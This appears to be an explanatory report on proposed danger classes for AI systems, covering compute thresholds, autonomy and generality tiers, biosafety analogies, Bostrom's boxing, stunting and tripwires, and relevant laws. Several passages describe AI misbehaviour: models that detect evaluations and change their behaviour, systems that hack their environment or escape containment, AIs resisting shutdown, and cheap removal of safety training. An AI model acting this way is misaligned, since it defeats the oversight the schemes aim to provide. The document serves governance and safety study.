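# Rating AI systems by danger: classes based on computing power, knowledge and self-improvement, and the safeguards for each

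## What would it mean to sort AI systems into danger classes?

A developer, regulator or auditor sorts AI systems into danger classes by the harm they could do, and each class carries duties. The idea comes from laboratory safety, where staff who handle a lethal airborne virus follow far stricter rules than staff who handle harmless bacteria. Since 2023, AI developers have run their own classification schemes, and researchers and governments have proposed or enacted others.

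Sorting AI systems into danger classes requires a measurement of each system, a rule that turns the measurement into a class, and a set of duties for whoever builds or runs a system in that class. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide that adapts ideas from nuclear and industrial safety, gives a simple example. It rates a system on several safety scales. If any rating is at 3, or may reach 3, the developer should air-gap the system (run it on machines with no network connection), follow strict protocols when interacting with it, and consult an ethics board and AI safety experts. This rule uses the worst rating. Averaging the same ratings could put a system with one alarming rating in a low-danger class.

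The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Danger classes are appealing partly because they let a government write a rule now and apply it only when a system reaches a set threshold, but this works only if the measurement tracks the danger.

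It also matters whether a class is assigned to a model or a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus everything built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers can also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead and act on the world, which makes the system more capable without changing the model. A class based on the model alone may therefore be too low for the system.

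### The quantities that schemes measure

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as adding two prices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main training run for a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

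**Inference compute** is the computation a finished model uses when someone runs it. A chatbot uses little to give the boiling time for an egg, but far more to plan a wedding within a budget, because it may generate pages of intermediate steps before it answers. Since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from this extra computation and from further training after the main run, so training compute alone is an incomplete measure of what a current system can do.

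**Generality** is the range of subjects and tasks in which a system is competent. An assistant that can draft a letter, explain a tax form and fix a spreadsheet is far more general than a chess program. Generality can be hard to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some models of molecular structure as general-purpose because biologists can adapt them to many tasks. It also describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", because they achieve expert-level results on hard examinations but fail at some basic tasks.

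**Autonomy** is how far a system acts without a person approving its steps. A travel assistant has little autonomy if it only suggests a train and leaves the decision to the traveller, and more if it buys the ticket, rebooks after a cancellation and claims the refund on its own. The more autonomously an agent operates, the harder it is for people to step in before a failure does harm, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the international report.

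**Self-improvement capacity** is a system's ability to raise its own performance or to do the research that produces a stronger successor. A bakery's ordering program that learns to predict bread sales more accurately gets better only at that task. When a coding assistant speeds up the software used to train the next coding assistant, the gains could compound, because the next one may speed up the work further. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, define the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, as AIs creating successively more intelligent AIs by improving their hardware or software.

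### Misuse and loss of control

An AI system can belong in a high class because people could use it to do great harm, or because it could do great harm that nobody intended. The first risk, misuse, includes helping someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. In the second, loss of control, at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be expensive, according to a summary of the international report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS calls this risk "hypothesized", which is fair because the report's evidence predates December 2025. There have since been real incidents. In 2026, several of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during cyberattacks.

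The two dangers call for different arithmetic. For misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected harm from each type of attack as

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The danger of the AI system is the difference between this figure with the system and without it. Some invented numbers show how it works. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $10 million.

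They then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service and less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It can exceed 1 for open release, which lets anyone download the model, because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety features. With a factor of 0.2 for vetted customers, the $10 million in the example falls to $2 million. The method is better supported than the numbers put into it. The cyber figures in the paper are illustrative assumptions, and for biological weapons Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number.

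Instead of extending the method to automated AI research, they propose measuring the pace of AI progress and looking for a model that breaks the trend. Automated AI research has no single route to harm, but it could worsen many dangers, including loss of control.

A single system can therefore rank high for misuse and low for loss of control, or the reverse. A program that proposes protein designs on request could earn a high class for misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a briefing on the report of the same name, cites the report's finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. The program would rank near the bottom for loss of control because it stops after answering a query and has no means of acting on anything. An agent that a company uses only internally, to run its training experiments overnight, would have a low misuse rating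 unless someone stole it, because outsiders cannot reach it. But it could rank high for loss of control because it works unattended, on the company's own machines, on the code of its successor.

The two dangers need different safeguards. Vetting customers and blocking dangerous questions do little to make the overnight agent safer, and a customer with bad intentions could still misuse a closely supervised protein tool. Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels combined both dangers in one number. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes level 3 as covering systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities, so knowing that a system was at level 3 was not enough to tell which safeguards it needed.

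### The biosafety analogy

Anthropic modelled those levels loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, describes four levels, each with containment suited to what the laboratory handles.

| Level | What the laboratory studies | Main containment |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Agents with no record of consistently causing disease in healthy adults | Standard microbiological practices; no special equipment |
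| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents that pose a danger if a worker inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Hand and eye washing, self-closing doors that lock, equipment to decontaminate waste |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infection | Safety cabinets for all experiments; air that flows from the hallway into the laboratory |
| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, for which no vaccine or therapy exists | Isolated zone or separate building; sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

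A biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, as the trade magazine Lab Manager explains, and the same organism can call for different levels depending on what the staff do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, of December 2020, drops both the sorting of organisms into risk groups and the biosafety levels themselves, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021). The manual instead recommends balancing safety measures against the actual risk case by case. The United States has kept its four levels, though CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory and takes assessment of each protocol as its core principle. Biosafety practice thus gives much more support to classing an AI system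 together with its use and surroundings than to assigning a model a permanent number.

The analogy weakens further when someone has to assess the hazard. Assessors of a known pathogen can draw on its history. *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from the previous edition of the American manual, lists what they consider: whether the agent can infect a host, how severe the disease is, whether vaccines or treatments exist, how it spreads and how small a dose can infect. For *Coxiella burnetii*, a bacterium that has caused many laboratory infections, the estimated infectious dose is ten inhaled particles. Nobody has a figure like that for an AI model before training it. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) says it is very difficult to predict when AI will acquire specific skills or knowledge, and developers find out by testing during and after training. Even these tests may be inconclusive.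 Several developers released recent models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

The closest biological parallel to a new AI model is a newly engineered organism. Information about the organism may be missing, and several research groups have reported engineered agents that turned out unexpectedly virulent. Where information is lacking, the American biosafety manual advises staff to consider additional safeguards until they have more data. A chart from North Dakota State University (NDSU) shows the strictest form of this practice, in which a close relative of a level 4 agent stays at level 4 until data justify a different level. An AI scheme could similarly start each new model in the class of its most dangerous relative. The manual also notes that excessive caution can burden staff unnecessarily and lead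 them to get round the safeguards.

AI systems also differ from microbes in that they may plan. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some AI models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Biological tests do miss hazards (animals infected with *Francisella tularensis* rarely infect their cagemates, yet the bacterium has caused many laboratory infections), but the organism does not adapt its behaviour to the test. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a microbe, and containment has to allow for a system that may look for gaps in it.

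A laboratory intends to keep its pathogens inside permanently, whereas most developers build a model for customers to use. The scales also differ, since biosafety levels stop at four while Anthropic left its own scale open-ended. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) criticises this choice because an open-ended scale may create a false sense of safety by implying that safeguards can always grow along with capabilities. This is a good objection, because adding a level 6 to a document is much easier than knowing what would contain a level 6 system.

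### Where the safeguard vocabulary comes from

Much of the language for the duties comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) asked how people could control an AI far more capable than themselves. He separated methods that shape what the system wants from methods that limit what it can do, and called the limiting methods "capability control". A summary of the chapter from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes four:

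- **Boxing** restricts the system's contact with the outside world, whether physically or by narrowing the information that goes in and out.
- **Incentive methods** arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals.
- **Stunting** weakens the system itself, for instance with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data.
- **Tripwires** are automatic checks that shut the project down if the system crosses a set line.

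Proposals for danger classes draw mainly on boxing, stunting and tripwires. Writers use different names for these safeguards, especially boxing. Barrett and Baum use "confinement" for restrictions built into an AI's own hardware or software, and "containment" for the wider set that includes measures taken by the rest of society.

Bostrom held that any of these methods must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, since it may be impossible to impose them afterwards. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, raises the worry that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only stall a dangerous system, and that one developer's restraint does not stop a less careful developer from building an unrestrained one. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI might still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable position. Classes that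 applied to every developer would address part of the worry. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue for common minimum thresholds because, when one company adopts weaker triggers for its safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it.

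## Which proposals sort AI systems this way, and what does each require?

People have proposed danger classes for AI systems since at least 2012. Some base the classes on the amount of computation that goes into a model, others on how independently a system acts or whether it could break out of its surroundings. A search of the web and preprints found no single text that sets classes by computing power, taught knowledge and self-improvement and then assigns firewalls, stunting and tripwires to them. Those elements come from different proposals.

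### Permits and air gaps

Stanford Law School's *AI Classification*, which first appeared in 2012, has four levels, each with a list of features and a rule about permits:

- Level A systems respond to queries and commands using internal datasets. They need no permit.
- Level B systems also draw on external data, such as the internet or readings from connected devices. A permit is optional.
- Level C systems do the same with minimal human intervention. The permit rule is "optional/mandatory".
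- Level D systems have robust, long-term autonomy, copy themselves, recursively improve themselves, imitate human action and exceed human intelligence. A permit is mandatory.

As the permits get stricter, systems must also comply more closely with a set of core principles for their life cycle, from "low/elevated" compliance at level A to "high" at level D.

A library's catalogue assistant would start at level A. It would move to B once it could search the web, and to C once it ordered books with little supervision. The step to D is much larger. It is also harder to apply, because the classification lists five features without specifying whether a system needs all of them. A simple computer worm copies itself but has little or no intelligence, so a regulator would have to decide whether copying is enough. Level C has a similar gap, because the classification doesn't specify when its permit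 becomes mandatory. How well a permit contains a system depends on its conditions, which the classification also leaves open.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* comes closer to a containment scheme. The guide rates an AI from 0 to 3 on each of four scales:

- Autonomy runs from a program that follows fixed rules to an agent that acts on motives of its own. An image classifier is at 1, and an agent that learns by interacting with its environment is at 2.
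- Goal complexity runs from software with no goal to a system that seeks to improve itself and can hide what it is after. At level 2, a system sets its own subgoals and may find ways to score well without doing the task.
- Escape potential runs from none to the ability and drive to break through most security. At level 2, the agent deliberately tries to hack its environment.
- Anthropomorphisation is how human the system seems. A calculator is at 0, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is at 2, and a system that people could mistake for a human in unrestricted conversation is at 3.

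A system rated 3 on any scale requires an air gap. For a system at level 2, the organisation should design its cybersecurity as if the AI were a weak human adversary, teach staff about AI hazards and set up an ethics board.

The last scale would arguably put many chatbots at level 3, because they can pass for human in a text conversation, and their developers would then have to take them off the internet. Seeming human may help a system manipulate people, but it is a weak reason to disconnect a homework helper that cannot escape. The escape scale suits its safeguard better, although according to the guide nobody could confine a level 3 system indefinitely. An air gap would only allow limited use of such a system for as long as it held.

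A separate part of the guide covers whatever the AI controls. Assessors estimate how quickly the AI's outputs take effect, how well operators can see what it is doing, how often they check and how easily they can correct a fault. They also rate how tightly the parts of the wider system depend on one another. For example, a trading program that acts within milliseconds while nobody watches needs extra monitoring. If a system is hard to correct and operators cannot take it offline, it needs a non-AI backup.

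In one worked example, the guide scores a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, 0 on all four scales and estimates that it could do at most about $200 of damage by moving around a home. A similar robot later got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics. Assessors can miss the worst case even for a vacuum cleaner, so their estimates for a general-purpose system should have wide margins.

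### Computing power as a trigger

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a table that sorts AI systems into four classes, ASL-1 to ASL-4. The capability triggers for the first three classes follow Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and the table adds computing power as a trigger. Each class above the first carries legal duties.

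ASL-1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and places no requirements on the developer. ASL-2 covers systems with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as instructions for a biological weapon that are too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine finds. The developer must register with a national authority before training, and national authorities audit the model wherever people can use it.

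ASL-3 has a hardware trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its capability trigger, like that of Anthropic's level 3, is either serious misuse risk or early autonomy. A national authority must approve the developer's safety plan before training, and the developer must later show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level.

ASL-4 has a hardware trigger of 10²⁷ FLOP and covers systems that could enable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as AI that performs all economically valuable cognitive tasks at the level of a human expert. An international agency would approve the safety plan and certify a formal proof that the model is secure and controllable, has a kill switch that nobody can remove, resists malicious use and is aligned with human values.

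Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tries, a formal proof covers every case within its assumptions. Engineers use such proofs for critical pieces of software, but they first need an exact statement of what the program must do, and there is no agreed statement for "alignment with human values".

An authority that approves plans before training cannot test the finished model, but it can use the hardware trigger because a developer can estimate the computation from the number of chips and the length of the run. The table does not specify whether one trigger is enough when the other is not met, as would happen with a very large but harmless model.

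### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) changed the basis of the classes, so that a system's tier depends mainly on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A month later, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, proposed a close variant in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

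A system has strong autonomy if it can perform multi-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight. A self-driving car meets this definition, but GPT-4 does not. Strong generality means that a system can do a wide range of tasks, including tasks it was not specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has strong generality, unlike AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Strong intelligence means that a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 does not.

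The institute attaches these duties:

- RT0 systems are weak in all three properties. They carry no duties.
- RT1 systems are strong in one. Developers can train them freely, but national authorities audit them wherever people can use them. The audits include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, both with and without access to its internal workings.
- RT2 systems are strong in two. The developer registers with its national authority before training. Before deployment, authorities must approve an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level.
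- RT3 systems are strong in all three, which the institute equates with AGI. The national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training. Before deployment, authorities must certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove.
- RT4 systems use more than 10²⁷ FLOP for training or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running. Nobody may train or deploy them until countries agree to lift the cap.

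AlphaFold is in RT1 because it outperforms every human at one narrow task. GPT-3, an early language model, is also in RT1 because it was general but unreliable. The more capable o3 is in RT2. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, would also be in RT2 or above, since the institute's examples list it as both general and intelligent. The assessment for a game-playing program would presumably be short, so this mistake would add little work.

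Rating a system too low is a more serious mistake than rating it too high. A protein-design tool that could help someone make a weapon might be strong only in intelligence, which would place it in RT1 with AlphaFold. None of the three properties measures how much harm a system's subject matter could do. The RT1 audit might catch the problem, but the tool would face no requirements before training and no numerical limit on its risk.

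The duties before training are also hard to apply. A developer has to register an RT2 system before anyone can test whether it matches human experts, so its tier at that point is a forecast. Only the RT4 trigger can be fully calculated in advance.

The Future of Life Institute models its requirements for RT2 on nuclear power, where American regulators require a study that estimates the annual risk of a meltdown at below one in a million. Nuclear engineers can estimate this risk from decades of records on pumps, valves and operator errors, but AI developers have much less data to work with.

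RT3 is stricter still, because it requires proof that the system will never resist being turned off. In the same document, the institute writes of AGI that "we have no idea how to control it". If that is right, no developer can meet the requirement, and RT3 in effect bans such systems until researchers learn how to control them. The institute responds that AI may soon be able to translate what a neural network has learned into code that people can verify. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a system as broad as AGI.

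Aguirre keeps the five tiers but asks for different evidence. At RT3 he requires a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). It must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays within an authorised limit, and it must cover alignment with human values, a requirement the institute had dropped since 2023. A guarantee is still very hard to provide, but a safety case can draw on tests and audits as well as proofs, which gives developers a starting point. His RT2 combines a safety case with independent audits. His RT1 is less strict than the institute's and requires safety cases only where the risk and use warrant them.

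He also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Without this rule, a developer could release a capable model as a passive chatbot in RT2 and leave customers to add the software that turns it into an agent.

### A ban set by computation

Only RT4 has a numerical trigger. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre explains why by separating what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. A prohibition needs a clear definition and practical enforcement, and computation is far easier to count than intelligence. Systems that governments only manage will involve many grey areas, which regulators can judge case by case. He accepts that computation is an imprecise measure, a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and treats the cap as a backstop.

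Aguirre counts data preparation, training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) toward the cap, along with the computation behind any larger model whose output was used to train a smaller one. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and uses its answers to train a second model with another 5 × 10²⁶. Each run is below the cap, but the second model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would be illegal. Without this rule, a developer could split a prohibited training run across a chain of models. Computation spent on trial models that people examine and discard does not count.

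The running cap limits a system's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed, a system would take about 116 days to perform as many operations as the training cap allows. It would need 100,000 chips running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. Which systems the cap covers would depend largely on whether thousands of copies serving separate customers count as one system. For a model in steady use, Aguirre approximates its speed as that of the whole cluster, so the cap could apply to a popular service as well as to a single very fast system.

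He outlines how to enforce the cap in stages, beginning in the United States. The government would ask companies to stop any training run above the cap, and within about a year it would require them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chipmakers would build controls into their hardware so that a large cluster needs regular permission from a remote authority to keep running. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe.

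Since legislation takes time, Aguirre wants liability to work sooner. Anyone who builds or runs a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it uses at most a tenth of the computation allowed by the caps. For example, a self-driving car would qualify as narrow, and a capable system that only answers questions would qualify as passive.

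Self-improvement has no tier of its own. Aguirre adds in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid AI that replicates itself, improves itself autonomously or is built to escape enclosure. Without such a ban, a small experimental program that rewrites its own code could be weak in all three properties and fall into RT0, where no requirements apply.

### Tiers for users

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a preprint from the SAFE AI Foundation, class systems mainly to settle who may use them. They argue that the debate about open and closed models confuses two decisions: how capable a system may become, and who may have a given capability. Their three tiers answer the second:

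- Tier 1, AI for Learning, serves students, teachers and the public. Developers deliberately limit what these systems can do, and anyone may use them anonymously or download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all that someone needs to run or alter it).
- Tier 2, AI for Exploration, serves researchers, developers and businesses. Registration, identity checks and monitoring increase with capability. Less capable systems in this tier may still have open weights.
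- Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is for vetted organisations doing high-consequence work, for instance in defence, aviation or finance. The public cannot download the weights. The operator logs every use and can slow, withdraw or retire the system.

Four assessments determine a system's tier, and the highest result applies. The first is capability, which assessors estimate from training compute, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and self-replication. Toh and Jain want the dangerous-capability tests to count most in deciding between Tiers 2 and 3. They let training compute raise a system's tier but never lower it. The European Union's AI Act gives compute a larger role by presuming systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP.

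The second assessment scores autonomy from 0 to 4. A system at 0 only responds to prompts. At 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints, at 3 it works for extended periods with authority to take external actions, and at 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or modify its own deployment. A homework tutor would normally belong in Tier 1, but if the same program could work for days with authority to send messages and spend money, its autonomy would push it towards Tier 3.

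The third concerns the consequences of failure in the system's field. A biological design tool gets a higher tier than an equally capable general assistant. This corrects the weakness in the RT tiers. The last covers declared purpose and demonstrated safety. A developer cannot lower a powerful agent's tier by describing it as educational, and a system whose safeguards have failed may move up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence.

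The preprint also states the access rule as a formula. Let *X* be the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download by anyone. Then

*X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

where *B* is the widest access allowed for a system with capability *C*, autonomy *A*, domain consequence *D* and demonstrated safety *S*. The limit *B* may never rise as any of the first three increases, and may never fall as demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a capability ceiling, above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

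A regulator would find *B* by choosing the widest access that keeps the expected risk within a set tolerance. Wider access raises the risk because it weakens the operator's control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tolerance is 10 units of harm a year, and a model would cause 40 with open download, 12 with registered users and 6 with vetted organisations. Only vetted access would be within the tolerance. Toh and Jain give no numbers for the risk, the tolerance or the ceiling, and they don't set a score at which Tier 3 begins. A regulator could adopt the principle today but would have to write most of the rules itself.

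Toh and Jain make a stronger case for keeping Tier 3 weights private. The operator of a hosted model can revoke access or repair a fault, but can't do either to a downloaded copy. The copy may also differ from the model that passed its safety tests. They cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Others used about a hundred examples to do the same to open models.

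This evidence is also a problem for Tier 2. A system should receive the broadest access its tier permits only if its safeguards survive hostile retraining. If removing the safeguards from most open models costs a few hundred dollars, few would meet this condition, and the broadest access in Tier 2 could be limited to systems that are safe even without safeguards.

Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. They acknowledge that weights leak, that some developers will publish anyway and that restrictions concentrate capability in fewer hands. The scheme is also limited because its access rules mainly address misuse. For loss of control, it relies chiefly on its capability ceiling, which comes from a separate technical report by the same foundation.

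### Where the elements appear

The schemes overlap less than their similar-looking tiers suggest.

| Scheme | Computing power | Self-improvement | Hacking and escape | Closest safeguards to isolation, stunting or tripwires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Law School | Not used | A feature of level D | Self-replication is a feature of level D | None specified beyond a permit and compliance |
| *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* | Not used | Part of level 3 for goal complexity | A scale of its own | Air gap and strict protocols for interaction |
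| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Thresholds at 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP | Not a trigger | Not a trigger | Kill switch at ASL-4 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025, and Aguirre | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Not a trigger; Aguirre would forbid it | Not a trigger; Aguirre would forbid systems designed to escape | Kill switch at RT3; caps on computation |
| Toh and Jain | One indicator of capability | Not a separate measure | Tests for cyberattack and replication | Limited capability at Tier 1; withdrawal of access at Tier 3 |

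*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* comes closest to the full combination, but it has no threshold for computing power and no class based on what developers teach a system. It also discusses a simple tripwire that automatically deactivates an AI if it suddenly scores far higher than expected, because operators can then assume that it has broken out and is altering its own score. The guide describes this tripwire only when discussing earlier research and does not require it at any level.

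The other schemes in the table also leave out what a system has been taught. A developer can limit an AI's hardware, its data, its means of acting on the world or the process by which it pursues a goal, and these schemes concentrate on hardware and action. Generality is related to knowledge, but it measures the range of tasks a system can perform, so a narrow system could still know a great deal about computer security. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed classes that do depend on what a system learns.

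In Bostrom's account, developers deliberately limit a system's abilities because it would otherwise be too dangerous to run. Toh and Jain instead limit the systems in their lowest tier, so that anyone can have them, and rely on vetting and logs for the most capable ones. Aguirre's caps are closer to Bostrom's limits because they restrict the speed and scale of the most powerful systems, but they apply equally to every developer and do not tighten from one tier to the next.

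## How well does computing power indicate danger?

Training compute is the only measure in these schemes that a regulator can calculate before a model exists. A developer plans in advance how large the model will be and how much data it will learn from, and those two numbers give a good estimate of the computation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are used to pass the token through the model and four to calculate how the parameter should change.

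Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the smaller number belongs in the formula. The result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

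A training run also leaves records of how much computing power it used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that cloud providers already bill customers by the chip-hour, and an auditor could convert those hours into the total computation used. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts students and small firms.

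Governments can also watch the supply of chips, which depends on only a few companies, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. For now, though, regulators mostly rely on the figures that developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on them.

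Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. As compute grows, a model's average prediction error falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear more suddenly. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Either way, a regulator who knows a model's training compute can guess roughly how capable it is, but not which dangerous things it can do.

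### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act now presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two states have since used the same 10²⁶ figure in their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million.

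The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP partly determined whether the rules covered existing models or only future ones. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covered GPT-4, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ was about five times GPT-4's training compute and initially exceeded that of every known model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year, so developers needed roughly a year to close that gap. As compute grows, a fixed threshold also covers many models that are no longer exceptional. Only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP by 2017, but more than 200 had done so when the Institute for Law & AI published its article.

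### Proposals that rely on computation

In 2023 the computer scientist David Dalrymple proposed two thresholds, without giving a number for either. Above the lower one, the "Frontier" threshold, state or international inspectors would test the model for dangerous capabilities during training. They could pause the run if the developer's precautions were too weak for the capabilities they found. Above the "Horizon" threshold, training would be illegal unless a supermajority of an expert board accepted the safety case and every country in the agreement consented.

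Like Aguirre's later plan, Dalrymple's proposal counts the operations used across a model's whole ancestry, including any model that wrote part of its training data. The count goes back to September 2021. It also weights operations by numerical precision: multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts as 1.2 operations, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as 1.

Both thresholds would rise slightly every day to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that might follow the end of a fixed pause. Experts could quickly lower them by vote after a discovery that made training more efficient.

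Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite Dalrymple's thresholds as one way to enforce a much broader plan. A single international facility would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and member countries would ban everyone else from training above a computing limit. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and cloud providers would block larger runs. An advantage of this limit is that it applies to any kind of AI, because every design needs computation. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall as algorithms improve, and that it may become unworkable if advanced models become small and cheap.

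The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It sets these limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
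- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

The treaty backs these totals with a hardware limit: nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. This would make a secret project on a legal cluster very slow. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

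The thresholds differ widely. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for the EU to presume systemic risk, but the draft treaty would have made training it a crime. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They chose a low limit to allow for that uncertainty and for better algorithms.

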